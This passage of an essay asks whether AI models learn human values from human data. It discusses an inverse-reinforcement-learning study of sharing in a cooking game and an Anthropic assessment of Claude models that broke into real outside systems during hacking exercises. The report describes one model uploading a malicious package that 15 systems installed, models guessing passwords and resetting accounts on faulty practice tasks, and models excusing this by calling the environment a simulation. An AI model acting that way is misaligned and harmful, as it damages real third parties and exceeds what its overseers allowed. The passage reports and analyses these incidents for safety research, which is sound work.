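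In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained an agent on each group's play using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. Both agents valued onions in their own pots, but the one trained on Latino players placed more value on the other cook having an onion. It also had the stronger preference for sharing in six new kitchens, without further training.

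The researchers then gave the agents a different problem, in which they could keep their savings or donate them to a poorer agent. The "Latino" agent donated more often. This required less generalization than it seems, because the researchers had in effect told the agents that money in this problem was like onions in the earlier one. They also didn't have people play the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino players would have donated more.

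It is also unclear how much culture the agents learned. The players' group accounted for only about 4% of the variance in sharing, judging from the published test statistic. In the second round, the players swapped sides, and the program helped a random half of them. Those players then shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first, so a minute of help affected sharing at least as much as the difference between the groups did. No money depended on the score, and the groups might have behaved differently if the stakes had been higher.

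Still, the experiment shows one way to connect knowing what people value with something like caring about it. The method inferred what a group seemed to value and made those values the agent's own rewards, so the agent acted on them without any innate sympathy. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the researchers built in a substitute for instinct when they decided that the agent would notice whether the other cook had an onion. Making a child notice such things about other people is a large part of what a social instinct does.

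### Break-ins during safety tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

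The models probably knew the relevant norms. In later tests that imitated the incidents, one excuse was that publishing a malicious package isn't really "attacking" the repository, which a model would have no reason to argue unless it knew the rule. The models might never have learned to follow such norms reliably, or later training might have overridden that disposition.

Some of the evidence points to later training. After pretraining, models practise on a very large number of tasks and receive rewards for completing them. Some of Mythos 5's practice tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. In a small fraction of cases, it guessed passwords or reset other people's accounts, and justified this by saying, correctly, that the website was fake. Unlike most children, models train in settings where most of the people they could hurt aren't real. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in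 simulations makes models too ready to conclude that they are in one.

However, Anthropic found that biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, which it should have done if practice had spoiled good norms. In tests of Claude Opus 5, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in this stage of training to about 1.7 near the end, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). So the norms don't seem to have been securely in place before the practice began, although even the early version had already had some post-training.

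Additional training in conduct did help. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 that started from the same point midway through this stage, with an average score of about 5.2. The released version finished at about 4.1. The other had more practice with tasks that taught limits, such as impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and finished at about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

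The most plausible interpretation is that the models had learned both the norms and the excuses people make for breaking them, and that later training hadn't made the models follow the norms reliably when a task was impossible. People with good upbringings also make excuses for breaking norms when they badly want to finish a job. The incidents are therefore evidence that knowing human norms isn't enough, but they don't show that a model can never acquire a dependable disposition to follow them.

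### What human data leaves to other training

Human text supplies content that developers could never write out themselves, such as what counts as a promise or which excuses a neighbour will accept. It also gives a model a huge range of characters to imitate, and other training has to determine which of them the model will resemble when it acts. That choice may take very little information. Picking one of a million characters would take only about 20 bits, which may be why a narrow set of examples can change a model so much. But as with innate drives, a mistake in those few bits could do great harm.

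The right character may also be missing from the training text. Hardly anyone has written about how to behave during a 30-hour task in a computer system that might be simulated. Tice and colleagues had to generate stories about AIs in such situations. A child in a situation that no rule covers may still care if someone gets hurt. Developers have to give a model something that serves the same purpose as that concern, then find out whether it works outside a simulation.
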